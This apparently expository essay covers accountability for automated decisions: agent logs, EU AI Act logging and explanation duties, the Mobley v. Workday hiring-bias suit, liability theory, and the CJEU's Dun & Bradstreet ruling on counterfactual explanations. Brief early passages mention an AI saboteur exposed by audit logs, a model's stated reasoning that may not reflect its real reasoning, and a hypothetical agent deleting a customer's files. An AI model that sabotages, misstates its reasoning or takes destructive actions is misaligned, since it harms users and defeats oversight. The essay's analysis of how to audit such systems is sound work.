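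Koopman would expect such end-to-end systems to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, like a stop sign mounted on a bus, though he does not say that this caused Waymo's violations. Developers can train a network to report what it detects while it drives. They then have to check that the driving depends on those reports, just as they have to check that a language model's answer depends on its chain of thought. One way to check is to edit the network's activations, as Karvonen and Marks did with hiring models.

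Agents built on language models are easier to follow in one respect, because a log can record every instruction they receive, every command they run and every file they change. This kind of evidence helped expose a saboteur in Anthropic's audit. The log will also include the model's written reasoning, but that is still only a stated reason.

Replaying an agent's decision is harder, because its answers vary randomly. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's files, and in 100 reruns it does so 30 times with a particular instruction and 5 times without it. The instruction clearly makes deletion more likely, but some deletions would have happened anyway, and the reruns cannot show whether the original was one of them. The operator must also have saved the exact version of the model and everything it read, since websites change and developers withdraw old models.

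### Logging duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act will require some records for the systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. The Act's term for developers is *providers*.

| Article | Who is responsible | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation |
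| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, suspend use if a risk appears, and report serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if someone has died |

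The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for most of these systems. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on amendments that delay them until December 2, 2027, for systems used in listed fields such as employment, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Articles 72 and 73 depend on the same classification, so in practice they apply from those dates too.

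Article 12 sets detailed minimum requirements for logs only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. For other systems, it leaves much to the provider and doesn't specify whether a log must include something like the worker's answer from Novi. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, because a rejected job applicant might not learn of possible bias until after the employer has deleted the relevant log.

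Article 73 would not have required anyone to report the Austin violations even if it had applied to them. It covers only serious incidents, which involve death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone has caused none of these. A provider might still discover such near misses through the monitoring that Article 72 requires.

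Most of the Act does not apply to cars, which the EU regulates through separate rules on vehicle approval. Future vehicle approval rules will have to take account of the Act's technical requirements, including logging.

Article 73 also protects evidence of what caused a serious incident. The provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that updates its software every few weeks would be wise to keep the old version, since a replay on the new one might not reproduce the failure.

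## Mobley v. Workday: liability and blame without proof of intent

A rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether software played any part in the decision. Derek Mobley guessed that it had in his case, and in February 2023 he sued Workday, a California company whose hiring software many large employers use. His lawsuit is now the main American test of whether applicants can hold a software vendor liable for unequal results without proving that anyone meant to discriminate.

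### More than 100 rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes some of these rejections. One company rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements allegedly matched those of the contract job he already had there.

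Mobley inferred from the hour of one such email that no person had read his application. "I'm smelling the smoke, not necessarily seeing the fire," he told *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says some employers did give her a reason, telling her she lacked the minimum qualifications for jobs when she had them.

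A long run of rejections proves little by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. At half that chance, about one in 48 would get none. With so many applicants, a good number must have records like Mobley's for reasons unrelated to race, age or disability.

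### What the 2024 ruling dropped and kept

Mobley alleged both disparate treatment, which requires proof of intent, and disparate impact, which does not. In July 2024, Judge Lin dismissed the disparate treatment claim and let the disparate impact claim proceed.

Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects. Lin answered that, under the appeals court's precedents, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. She allowed him to ask to revive the claim if he found proof of intent during *discovery*, when each side has to hand over evidence.

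At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they make the claim plausible. Lin thought the number of rejections, their timing and the alleged bias in Workday's training data were enough. She observed that Workday was the common factor in 100 rejections by many different employers.

Workday also argued that discrimination law did not apply to it, because it sells software and employs none of these applicants. But the federal statutes also cover an employer's agents. Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated part of their traditional role in hiring to Workday's tools, which allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. If vendors were exempt, an employer could outsource its screening, and applicants rejected at that stage would have nobody to sue over it.

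Dropping the intent claim reduced the possible remedies as well as the burden of proof. Under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, victims of intentional discrimination can win compensation for distress and, in some cases, punitive damages. Victims of disparate impact can generally win only back pay and orders to change the practice. US law therefore lets applicants establish liability without proving intent, but intent still affects what they can recover.

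### Disparate impact, step by step

The doctrine comes from a 1971 Supreme Court case, *Griggs v. Duke Power*. A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black candidates than White ones, and the company could not show that either had much to do with doing the work. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII. A claim has three steps:

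1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a significant disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Even at the first step, the applicant must therefore connect the statistical gap to a practice, such as the use of a particular tool. She can do this without knowing which features of a résumé the tool penalized. Title VII also lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That provision predates modern machine learning, but it suits a model whose inputs interact in ways nobody can separate.

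Reasons matter again at the second step, where the employer has to justify using the tool, usually with a *validation study*. The study might show, for instance, that people whom the software rated "strong" went on to do the job better than people it rated "fair". The employer is justifying its own choice of tool, so it doesn't have to describe how the software scored anyone. An explanation of a score generated by the software would not be a substitute.

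People who would judge AI by its outcomes can be fairly comfortable with this, since a validation study is evidence of reliability. But a validation study can go wrong in the same way as the health-risk score. The plaintiffs allege, and Workday disputes, that Workday's tools learn what a good candidate looks like from employers' existing workforces. A model trained that way might be very accurate at predicting whom managers tend to hire and much less accurate at predicting who would do the work well. An employer, like a lender, also never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

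The third step resembles what the CFPB's examiners did when they searched for less discriminatory credit models. An applicant could win by pointing to another tool that selects equally good workers with a smaller gap, without anyone having to find out what was wrong with the first one. In practice, she would have to test both tools on real applications, which an outsider can rarely do.

Age claims are easier for employers to defend against. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can win by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it does not have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In Mobley's case, the only applicants who have so far joined as a group are suing over age, so this weaker standard applies to their claims.

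### From one applicant to 15,000

Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join the age claim. Workday had argued that nobody could belong to such a group because it didn't recommend or screen out applicants. Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and to the company's description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

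Workday also objected that employers use the tools differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin replied that the members were alike in the way that mattered, since the same system had allegedly made all of them compete on unequal terms. In her view, the court could decide whether that system disadvantaged older people once for the whole group. She was applying a lenient standard, however, and Workday could challenge the group again after both sides had gathered evidence.

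More than 15,000 people had joined by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Their claims rest on disputed law, because appeals courts covering other parts of the country have held that only existing employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate impact claims over age. HR Dive reports that Lin disagreed with Workday on this point in 2026, and in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

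Her order of June 22, 2026, widened the case. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law could not protect people in other states applying for jobs outside California. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its screening from its California headquarters, and Lin held that this allegation was enough for the law to apply. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she treated Workday as directly liable for its own conduct under that law, so the plaintiffs would not first have to show that one of Workday's customers was liable.

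The same order allowed Hughes's disability claim, which concerns asthma and surviving cancer, to proceed. She alleges that hiring software can infer poor health from *proxies*, meaning facts that tend to go along with it, such as medical leave or a gap in employment. A tool could then penalize sick people without receiving a diagnosis. In Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday repeated its standard reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That could be true without defeating the claim, since an employer may regard an unbroken work history as a qualification.

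Lin did not decide whether Workday's tools penalize gaps. In a podcast on the ruling, lawyers at Duane Morris, a firm that advises employers, note that Workday had not argued that the allegation was insufficient. Workday argued only that the court's earlier permission to amend the complaint did not cover the allegation. Lin dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

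### What the plaintiffs can prove

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes of applicants for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs' expert found that rejection rates differed from what chance would produce by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. Courts have often treated a gap of two or three standard deviations as enough to rule out chance.

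But a standard deviation measures how sure we can be that a gap exists, and says little about its size. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the selection rates of two groups with *n* applicants each, and *p* is the overall rate, the number of standard deviations is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose each group has a million applicants, and employers advance 20% of one group and 19% of the other. The formula gives 0.01 / 0.00056, or almost 18 standard deviations, yet the impact ratio is 0.95, well above four-fifths. With only 1,000 applicants in each group, the same gap would be about 0.6 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The plaintiffs' figures are good evidence that chance did not produce the disparities, but they don't show how large the disparities are or whether Workday's tools caused them.

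Workday disputed causation in two filings on November 10, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes. The company says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyze age because the data contained no ages. It also says that the case involves three separate features built by two companies, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. Workday says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that any of the features scored them.

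Workday also points out that the applicants' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is limited evidence about how outcomes differ with and without the features, because people joined the lawsuit after employers had rejected them. Their declarations would mostly describe rejections whether or not the software made things worse. A more informative comparison would include everyone who applied to each employer and measure whether the gap between groups grew after the employer turned a feature on.

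The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the applicant data they need. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to demand them. Some customers had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Beeler encouraged everyone to reach an agreement.

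She also ruled that Workday could withhold the results of its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. Workday can therefore assure the public that it tests its products rigorously without showing the plaintiffs what the tests found. But it had to produce demographic reports on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools in its hiring, so Beeler thought the reports could show what it knew about disparities.

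The plaintiffs can't easily get substitute evidence by submitting altered applications either, because each employer configures the software for its own jobs and a tester would see only the employer's final answer. Workday's features are different products from the language models that favored Black applicants in other researchers' tests, so those results aren't evidence about Workday's features.

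Lin will hear arguments on both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the age group, Workday wants her to dismiss the members' claims but leave each member free to sue alone. Few people could afford to prove a statistical disparity across hundreds of employers to recover some lost wages, so a procedural ruling may determine whether anyone ever tests the claim on its merits.

### Federal retreat and state laws

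Applicants can rely less on the federal government now than when Mobley sued. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported him in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the commission cited guidance on AI and adverse impact that it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact liability in an executive order titled *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The commission instructed its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against unjustified disparate impact by organizations that receive federal funds.

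According to the order, the doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. This argument has some merit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, Connecticut, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done better than Black ones. The city feared a disparate impact suit, but the court held that discarding the results for this reason was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost. An employer that adjusts its software's scores by race to improve an impact ratio could also be liable for disparate treatment. The doctrine's second step is supposed to relieve the pressure by letting an employer keep a test it can justify.

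An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so private lawsuits like Mobley's continue. State laws differ. California's regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025 and make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, regardless of intent. Under a Texas law that took effect the same day as Illinois's, disparate impact alone is not enough to show an intent to discriminate with AI. Connecticut employers have been unable since October 2026 to cite their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

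### Liability without intent in other fields

Courts can also do without intent outside discrimination law. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that many legal rules depend on what someone knew or meant. If AI programs have no intentions, a company could escape those rules by replacing a person with a program. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge the people and companies behind the program by objective standards, either by presuming that they intended the foreseeable results or by asking whether they took reasonable care. They argue that replacing a human agent with software should not reduce the care a company owes the public.

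Negligence still involves reasons, because a court has to look at what precautions were available, what they cost and why the developer did not take them. *Strict liability* removes that inquiry by making whoever causes the harm pay for it, however careful they were.

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a vendor's software will cause $3 million of harm, and $1 million of testing would halve that. Under strict liability, the vendor would pay $3 million if it skipped the tests and $2.5 million if it ran them, so it would run them, and a court would not have to decide whether testing was reasonable. Under negligence, a vendor that runs the required tests pays only for the tests, and the victims bear the remaining $1.5 million. Shavell argued that under negligence, careful companies may do too much of a risky activity because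 they don't pay for the harm that care fails to prevent.

Both rules depend on victims coming forward. If only one in ten of the people harmed ever sues, the strictly liable vendor expects to pay $300,000 without testing and $150,000 with it. Testing would cost $1 million to save $150,000, so the vendor has no financial reason to do it. Few victims are likely to sue in hiring, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. Even if they suspect it and sue, an employer can defeat the claim without the court deciding whether it used AI, as shown by two recent decisions discussed in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026).

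The European Union has tried to make liability easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

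An injured person may be unable to prove a defect in a system that only its developer can inspect. Under the directive, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that what remains unproven is likely. A passenger hurt by a driverless taxi could therefore win without identifying the fault in its software. The company can rebut these presumptions, which gives it a motive to find out what its system did.

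This would not help someone like Mobley. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, and according to its preamble, discrimination by itself does not trigger liability. It also applies mainly to manufacturers, so it usually does not cover an organization that only uses an AI system. The European Commission proposed a second directive, on claims against those at fault for harm from AI, that could have helped with discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025.

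### Whether liability changes conduct

There is little direct evidence that the threat of liability has made employers or vendors reduce bias. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reported that lawyers and employers were watching the case closely, and that Johns Hopkins, Maryland's largest private employer, was preparing to move much of its hiring onto Workday. Customers can leave Workday's AI features off, so the move is not necessarily careless.

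The clearest effect so far has been on paperwork. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests, so that privilege will protect the results as it protected Workday's. Lawyers in the Duane Morris podcast also suggest that employers review whether their contracts make them or the vendor pay. A company could follow all of this advice without changing any hiring decisions. Hidden test results are also less useful for accountability, because applicants and regulators can't learn from them. New York's employers had a similar motive when they paid for audits and declined to publish them.

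Liability may still encourage companies to run tests they would otherwise skip, and to act on the results in private. Medicine, where the threat of lawsuits is much older, gives some reason to doubt this. A 2020 review in *JAMA* by Michelle Mello and colleagues found that most studies detected no link between a higher risk of malpractice liability and better care. Meta's response to its housing settlement was far more visible than any response in hiring, but Meta had a numerical target and a reviewer checking it every four months.

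### Blame and reasons

If Mobley won on disparate impact, Workday would owe some applicants money and might have to change its software, but the verdict would not establish that anyone had behaved badly. Many philosophers consider this a serious omission, because someone can owe money for a harm without being to blame for it.

P. F. Strawson argued in his classic *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that blame responds to the good or ill will people show us. If someone steps on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contemptuous act. T. M. Scanlon connects blame more directly to reasons. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarizes his view: we blame people when the reasons behind their conduct violate the standards of our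 relationship with them, and we change our attitude toward them as a result. David Shoemaker distinguishes several kinds of moral responsibility, including answerability, which depends on being able to cite the reasons for what one did.

If these philosophers are right, we cannot learn whom to blame from test results, however many we collect. An impact ratio measures what happened to people, not anyone's attitude toward them. The software itself is a poor candidate for blame because it has no ill will toward anyone.

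In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We hold people responsible for a machine when they can control it and foresee what it will do. The makers of a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may be unable to do either, and its users understand it even less. Matthias concluded that blaming any of them in such cases would be unjust.

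The usual reply is that people decide to build, sell and use these machines, and have reasons for doing so. An employer that buys screening software to save time, and never asks whether it rejects older applicants more often, has shown how little it cares about them. Its ignorance is no excuse, because it could have checked. A vendor that found a disparity in its own tests and kept selling the product would deserve more blame. A vendor that tested thoroughly but missed a disparity might owe compensation but deserve little blame. Lima and colleagues cite the philosopher Deborah Johnson for the view that responsibility gaps come from human choices about what to build, and never from the technology alone.

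This reply deals with most of Matthias's problem but not all of it. Sometimes a system will harm people even though everyone involved took reasonable care. Strict liability can then ensure that the victims are compensated, and perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with many ordinary accidents. Responsibility can also be divided among so many parties that no one accepts it. Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions. A customer could answer that it relied on Workday's ratings, and a recruiter could say that she only looked at the top of the list.

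Assigning blame among the people involved requires finding out what each one knew and why they went ahead. Investigators can look for these people's reasons in emails, contracts and test reports, without relying on explanations from the software. In the Workday case, the most useful of these documents may be the bias tests, which the plaintiffs cannot see. A disparate impact claim lets the plaintiffs pursue the company without that evidence, but it does not determine who is to blame.

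### Explanations that move the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that a system that explains its decisions could make blame harder to assign. They are concerned with explanations that a system produces after a decision, such as a list of the factors that counted against an applicant. If people blame those who act for bad reasons, a program that appears to give reasons will look like something they can blame. It may also seem more intentional and more capable than a program that gives none, and psychologists have found that people assign more blame to agents who seem intentional or capable.

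Explanations could also shift blame toward the people a decision affects. Telling applicants what would have changed a decision suggests that the result was under their control. Lima and colleagues give the example of a lender that tells people they lack enough collateral, which doesn't help someone who has none to offer. A developer that wanted to avoid criticism could exploit both effects, since it chooses what kind of explanation its product gives. Lima and colleagues borrow the term *agency laundering* for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect decision.

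Most of this is prediction. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed algorithms for harm. In one, people blamed a program that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed a human judge. But those studies did not compare systems that explain themselves with systems that don't, so they can't show that explanations add to the blame. It is also unclear how much the public's instincts would affect a lawsuit, because the law can hold a developer liable regardless of whom people resent. Lima and colleagues reply that public opinion influences which laws get passed.

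They would keep explanations, but they also recommend models simple enough for people to follow directly, records of human decisions starting when an organization commissions a system, and binding regulation in place of voluntary promises. In Mobley's case, nobody has tried to blame the algorithm. Workday points to its customers, who have their own records of when they switched the software on and what they did with its ratings.

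## A refused phone contract in Austria: the affected person's claim to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. Unlike the applicants suing Workday, who want a court to judge a pattern across millions of decisions, she wanted to know how the assessment had reached this one result. Her request led to an important European ruling on what organizations must tell the people their systems assess.

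### A good score and a refusal

The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rates people's creditworthiness for other businesses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), decided what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which calls the customer CK.

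Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to answer CK. The company challenged the order, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this information did not allow CK to understand how the company had arrived at the score. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, accepted that the company had complied, even though it had told CK nothing new.

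CK then went to court herself to have the ruling enforced. Vienna's administrative court noticed that the information the company had given her showed very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. Stated reasons often leave out a factor that affected the decision, but these were worse because they supported approving her contract.

### What the court required

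The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to all of this.

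In February 2025 the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how. The complexity of the company's system did not excuse it from explaining this. But sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy the GDPR either, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court reasoned that people need an explanation they can understand in order to exercise another GDPR right, the right to give their view of an automated decision and contest it.

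The word "actually" rules out a plausible explanation that is unrelated to how the system works. But CK would probably struggle to tell such an explanation from a true one. Advocate General Richard de la Tour's (2024) non-binding opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would have required giving her enough information to verify a "causal link" between the method and the result. The judgment does not repeat that test. CK had grounds for suspicion only because a very good rating was inconsistent with a refusal. If the company had sent her a false account that fitted the refusal, she would probably have believed it.

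A judge or regulator may be able to check information that the affected person cannot see. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much she may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The regulator's or court's access resembles the confidential access that Casper and colleagues want for auditors, but it begins only after someone complains.

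The company that had calculated the score also had a duty to explain. The CJEU had already ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another business "draws strongly" on it. A rating agency whose scores are used this way cannot avoid the duty by saying, as Workday does, that its customers make the decisions.

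CK's experience is discouraging for other customers, because few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for as long as she did. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the federal court had decided in her favor. The case then went back to Vienna because, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to settle the dispute.

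### The explanation right in the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the affected person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, which in a case like CK's would probably be the phone company, must provide it. Because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, it should matter most to people refused by an employee who relied on a score.

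People probably cannot use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III when it delayed the high-risk rules. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it may formally apply already. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until those rules apply in December 2027, a deployer can argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk and that it therefore owes no explanation.

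Courts have already received questions about Article 86. In a Bulgarian case, a phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer objected that the company had calculated its charges automatically. The Sofia court referred 17 questions to the CJEU, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The first, set out in the CJEU's *YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), is whether Article 86 entitles a customer to know how, and from what parameters, a company generated automated invoices. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026), Smith identified this and one other pending case as the first to rely on the Act's substantive provisions, and thought that neither could succeed under Article 86 yet. The Bulgarian customer may also have difficulty because phone billing does not obviously belong to any of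 the Act's high-risk fields.

### One wrong refusal in an accurate system

Suppose an audit established that 900 of the 1,000 people a credit agency had rated as unable to pay would have failed to pay, and that the agency made mistakes equally often for men and women and for every ethnic group. The agency could fairly call its system accurate and even-handed, but CK would learn only that she had a one in ten chance of having been refused wrongly. Somebody would have to examine her case to find out whether she was one of the 100 people rated wrongly.

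People who judge AI by outcomes can reply by comparing its decisions to criminal trials, which are a just procedure despite some wrong verdicts. But this comparison gives some support to explanations, which help people correct a procedure's mistakes. Defendants hear the evidence, answer it and can appeal, and trials would convict more innocent people if defendants could do none of this.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanations because they need them for *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. Someone who knows the rules can plan around them, and can later object that an institution misapplied a rule or that the rule is a bad one. Without that knowledge, CK could only repeat that she was able to pay. Vredenburgh's argument does not depend on whether an explanation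 would have got CK the phone contract. It would also apply to a very accurate system, because a person who was refused correctly still has to decide what to do next.

Seth Lazar, another philosopher, bases the duty to explain on the power organizations exercise when they use AI systems to decide what other people may have or do. In his view, such power is acceptable only if its holders exercise it legitimately and with proper authority. Members of the community must be able to tell whether they do, so those in charge must be able to explain their decisions. Lazar argued in 2024 that they owe at least some of these explanations to the public. His argument supports openness about how a credit agency rates people more directly than it supports a private letter to CK.

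An organization could also correct a wrong refusal without explaining it. The GDPR gives people in CK's position the right to have a human intervene, and an employee who saw her payslips might approve the contract. For a small contract this may be the cheapest remedy. But a customer who doesn't know what counted against her may bring the wrong evidence, and an employee who can see the score may defer to it, as participants often did in the experiments Buijsman describes. The next company to request her rating would also get the same one.

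### Explaining a decision by testing it

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an easier way to explain a profile like CK's, in which the company tells her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in a 2017 paper on the GDPR. They also discuss it in *Could Counterfactuals Explain Algorithmic Decisions Without Opening the Black Box?* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2018).

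If *x* is a person's data and *f* is the system, the explanation is the altered data *x*′ that solves:

minimize *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = approve

Here *d* measures how different the two sets of data are. Anyone who can submit inputs can search for *x*′ by trial and error, so the explanation does not depend on any reasons generated by the system. A counterfactual explanation concerns one person's file, unlike paired tests of hiring models, which are used to look for a tendency across thousands of applications.

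As an invented example, suppose a credit agency approves anyone who scores at least 50 under this rule:

score = income in thousands of euros + 4 × years of credit history + 2 × years at current address − 10 if the address is in a flagged district

An applicant earns €30,000, has four years of credit history, and has lived for two years in a flagged district. Her score is 30 + 16 + 4 − 10 = 40, and the agency refuses her. A tester who doesn't know the rule resubmits her file with one detail changed at a time and finds four changes that would each have raised her score to exactly 50.

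| Detail changed | Actual value | Value that would have been approved |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €40,000 |
| Credit history | 4 years | 6.5 years |
| Time at current address | 2 years | 7 years |
| District | Flagged | Any other |

All four explanations are true, and the agency can choose which one to send. If it mentions only her income, she won't learn that her district lowered her score by 10 points, which could matter a lot if most of the people who live there belong to an ethnic minority. Choosing the smallest change would still require someone to decide how much income counts as the same distance as one year. If €1,000 does, credit history is the smallest of the three numerical changes, at 2.5 units, but if €10,000 does, income is the smallest, at 1 unit.

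The explanations are also poor guides to what she should do. If she moved to another district, her years at her current address would reset to zero, and she would still be refused with a score of 46. If she stayed, her credit history and time at the address would both lengthen, and she would reach 50 after only 20 months. In the interview, Mittelstadt also warns that a loan applicant who is told that an income of £35,000 would have been enough may assume that any higher income would be too. A complex system might still refuse her at more than £40,000 because of a change in tax bracket.

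None of the four explanations shows that the rule is a good one. The tester found that the district made a difference, but not whether its residents are less likely to pay their bills, or whether it would be fair to count the district against the customer even if they were. Wachter accepts that counterfactuals leave such questions open and says that people still need to ask why a system works as it does. Russell doubts that an account of where a system's weights came from would help an applicant much. He may be right about someone who only wants a loan, but such an account would be useful to a customer who thinks the agency should not consider her address.

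### Advice from an authority

Many researchers like counterfactual explanations because they tell people how to get what they want. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk sees a hidden drawback when the state makes the decision. A citizen who receives such an explanation can change the decision, but she cannot examine the advice and has to take it on authority. The officials who run the system choose which changes to suggest, which gives them power over how she lives.

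Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses software to estimate the risk of harm at home and tells parents what would lower their score. It might advise them to keep appointments, quit drinking or move house. Parents afraid of losing a child would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. Their compliance would make the system's predictions more accurate, which would make the system harder to reform.

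Pamuk acknowledges that social workers have similar power when they tell parents what to change, but parents can argue with a social worker and ask how a suggestion would help their child. Her objection is weaker against a private company, since customers can often go elsewhere. CK, however, could not easily avoid a rating agency whose scores other companies also buy. The objection is strongest when the organization that made the decision also picks the explanation. If the applicant in the example could run the tests herself, the agency could not hide the effect of her district.

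### A right to run the tests

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes *counterfactual interrogation rights*, which would let someone refused a loan, a job or a home submit altered versions of her own data, see whether the decision changes, and use the results in an appeal. She could do this without first filing a lawsuit, and the organization would not have to disclose its model's internals. Stewart argues that laws have focused on helping people understand decisions and neglected the evidence needed to challenge them. For example, a person told that her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation of sorts but cannot check the number.

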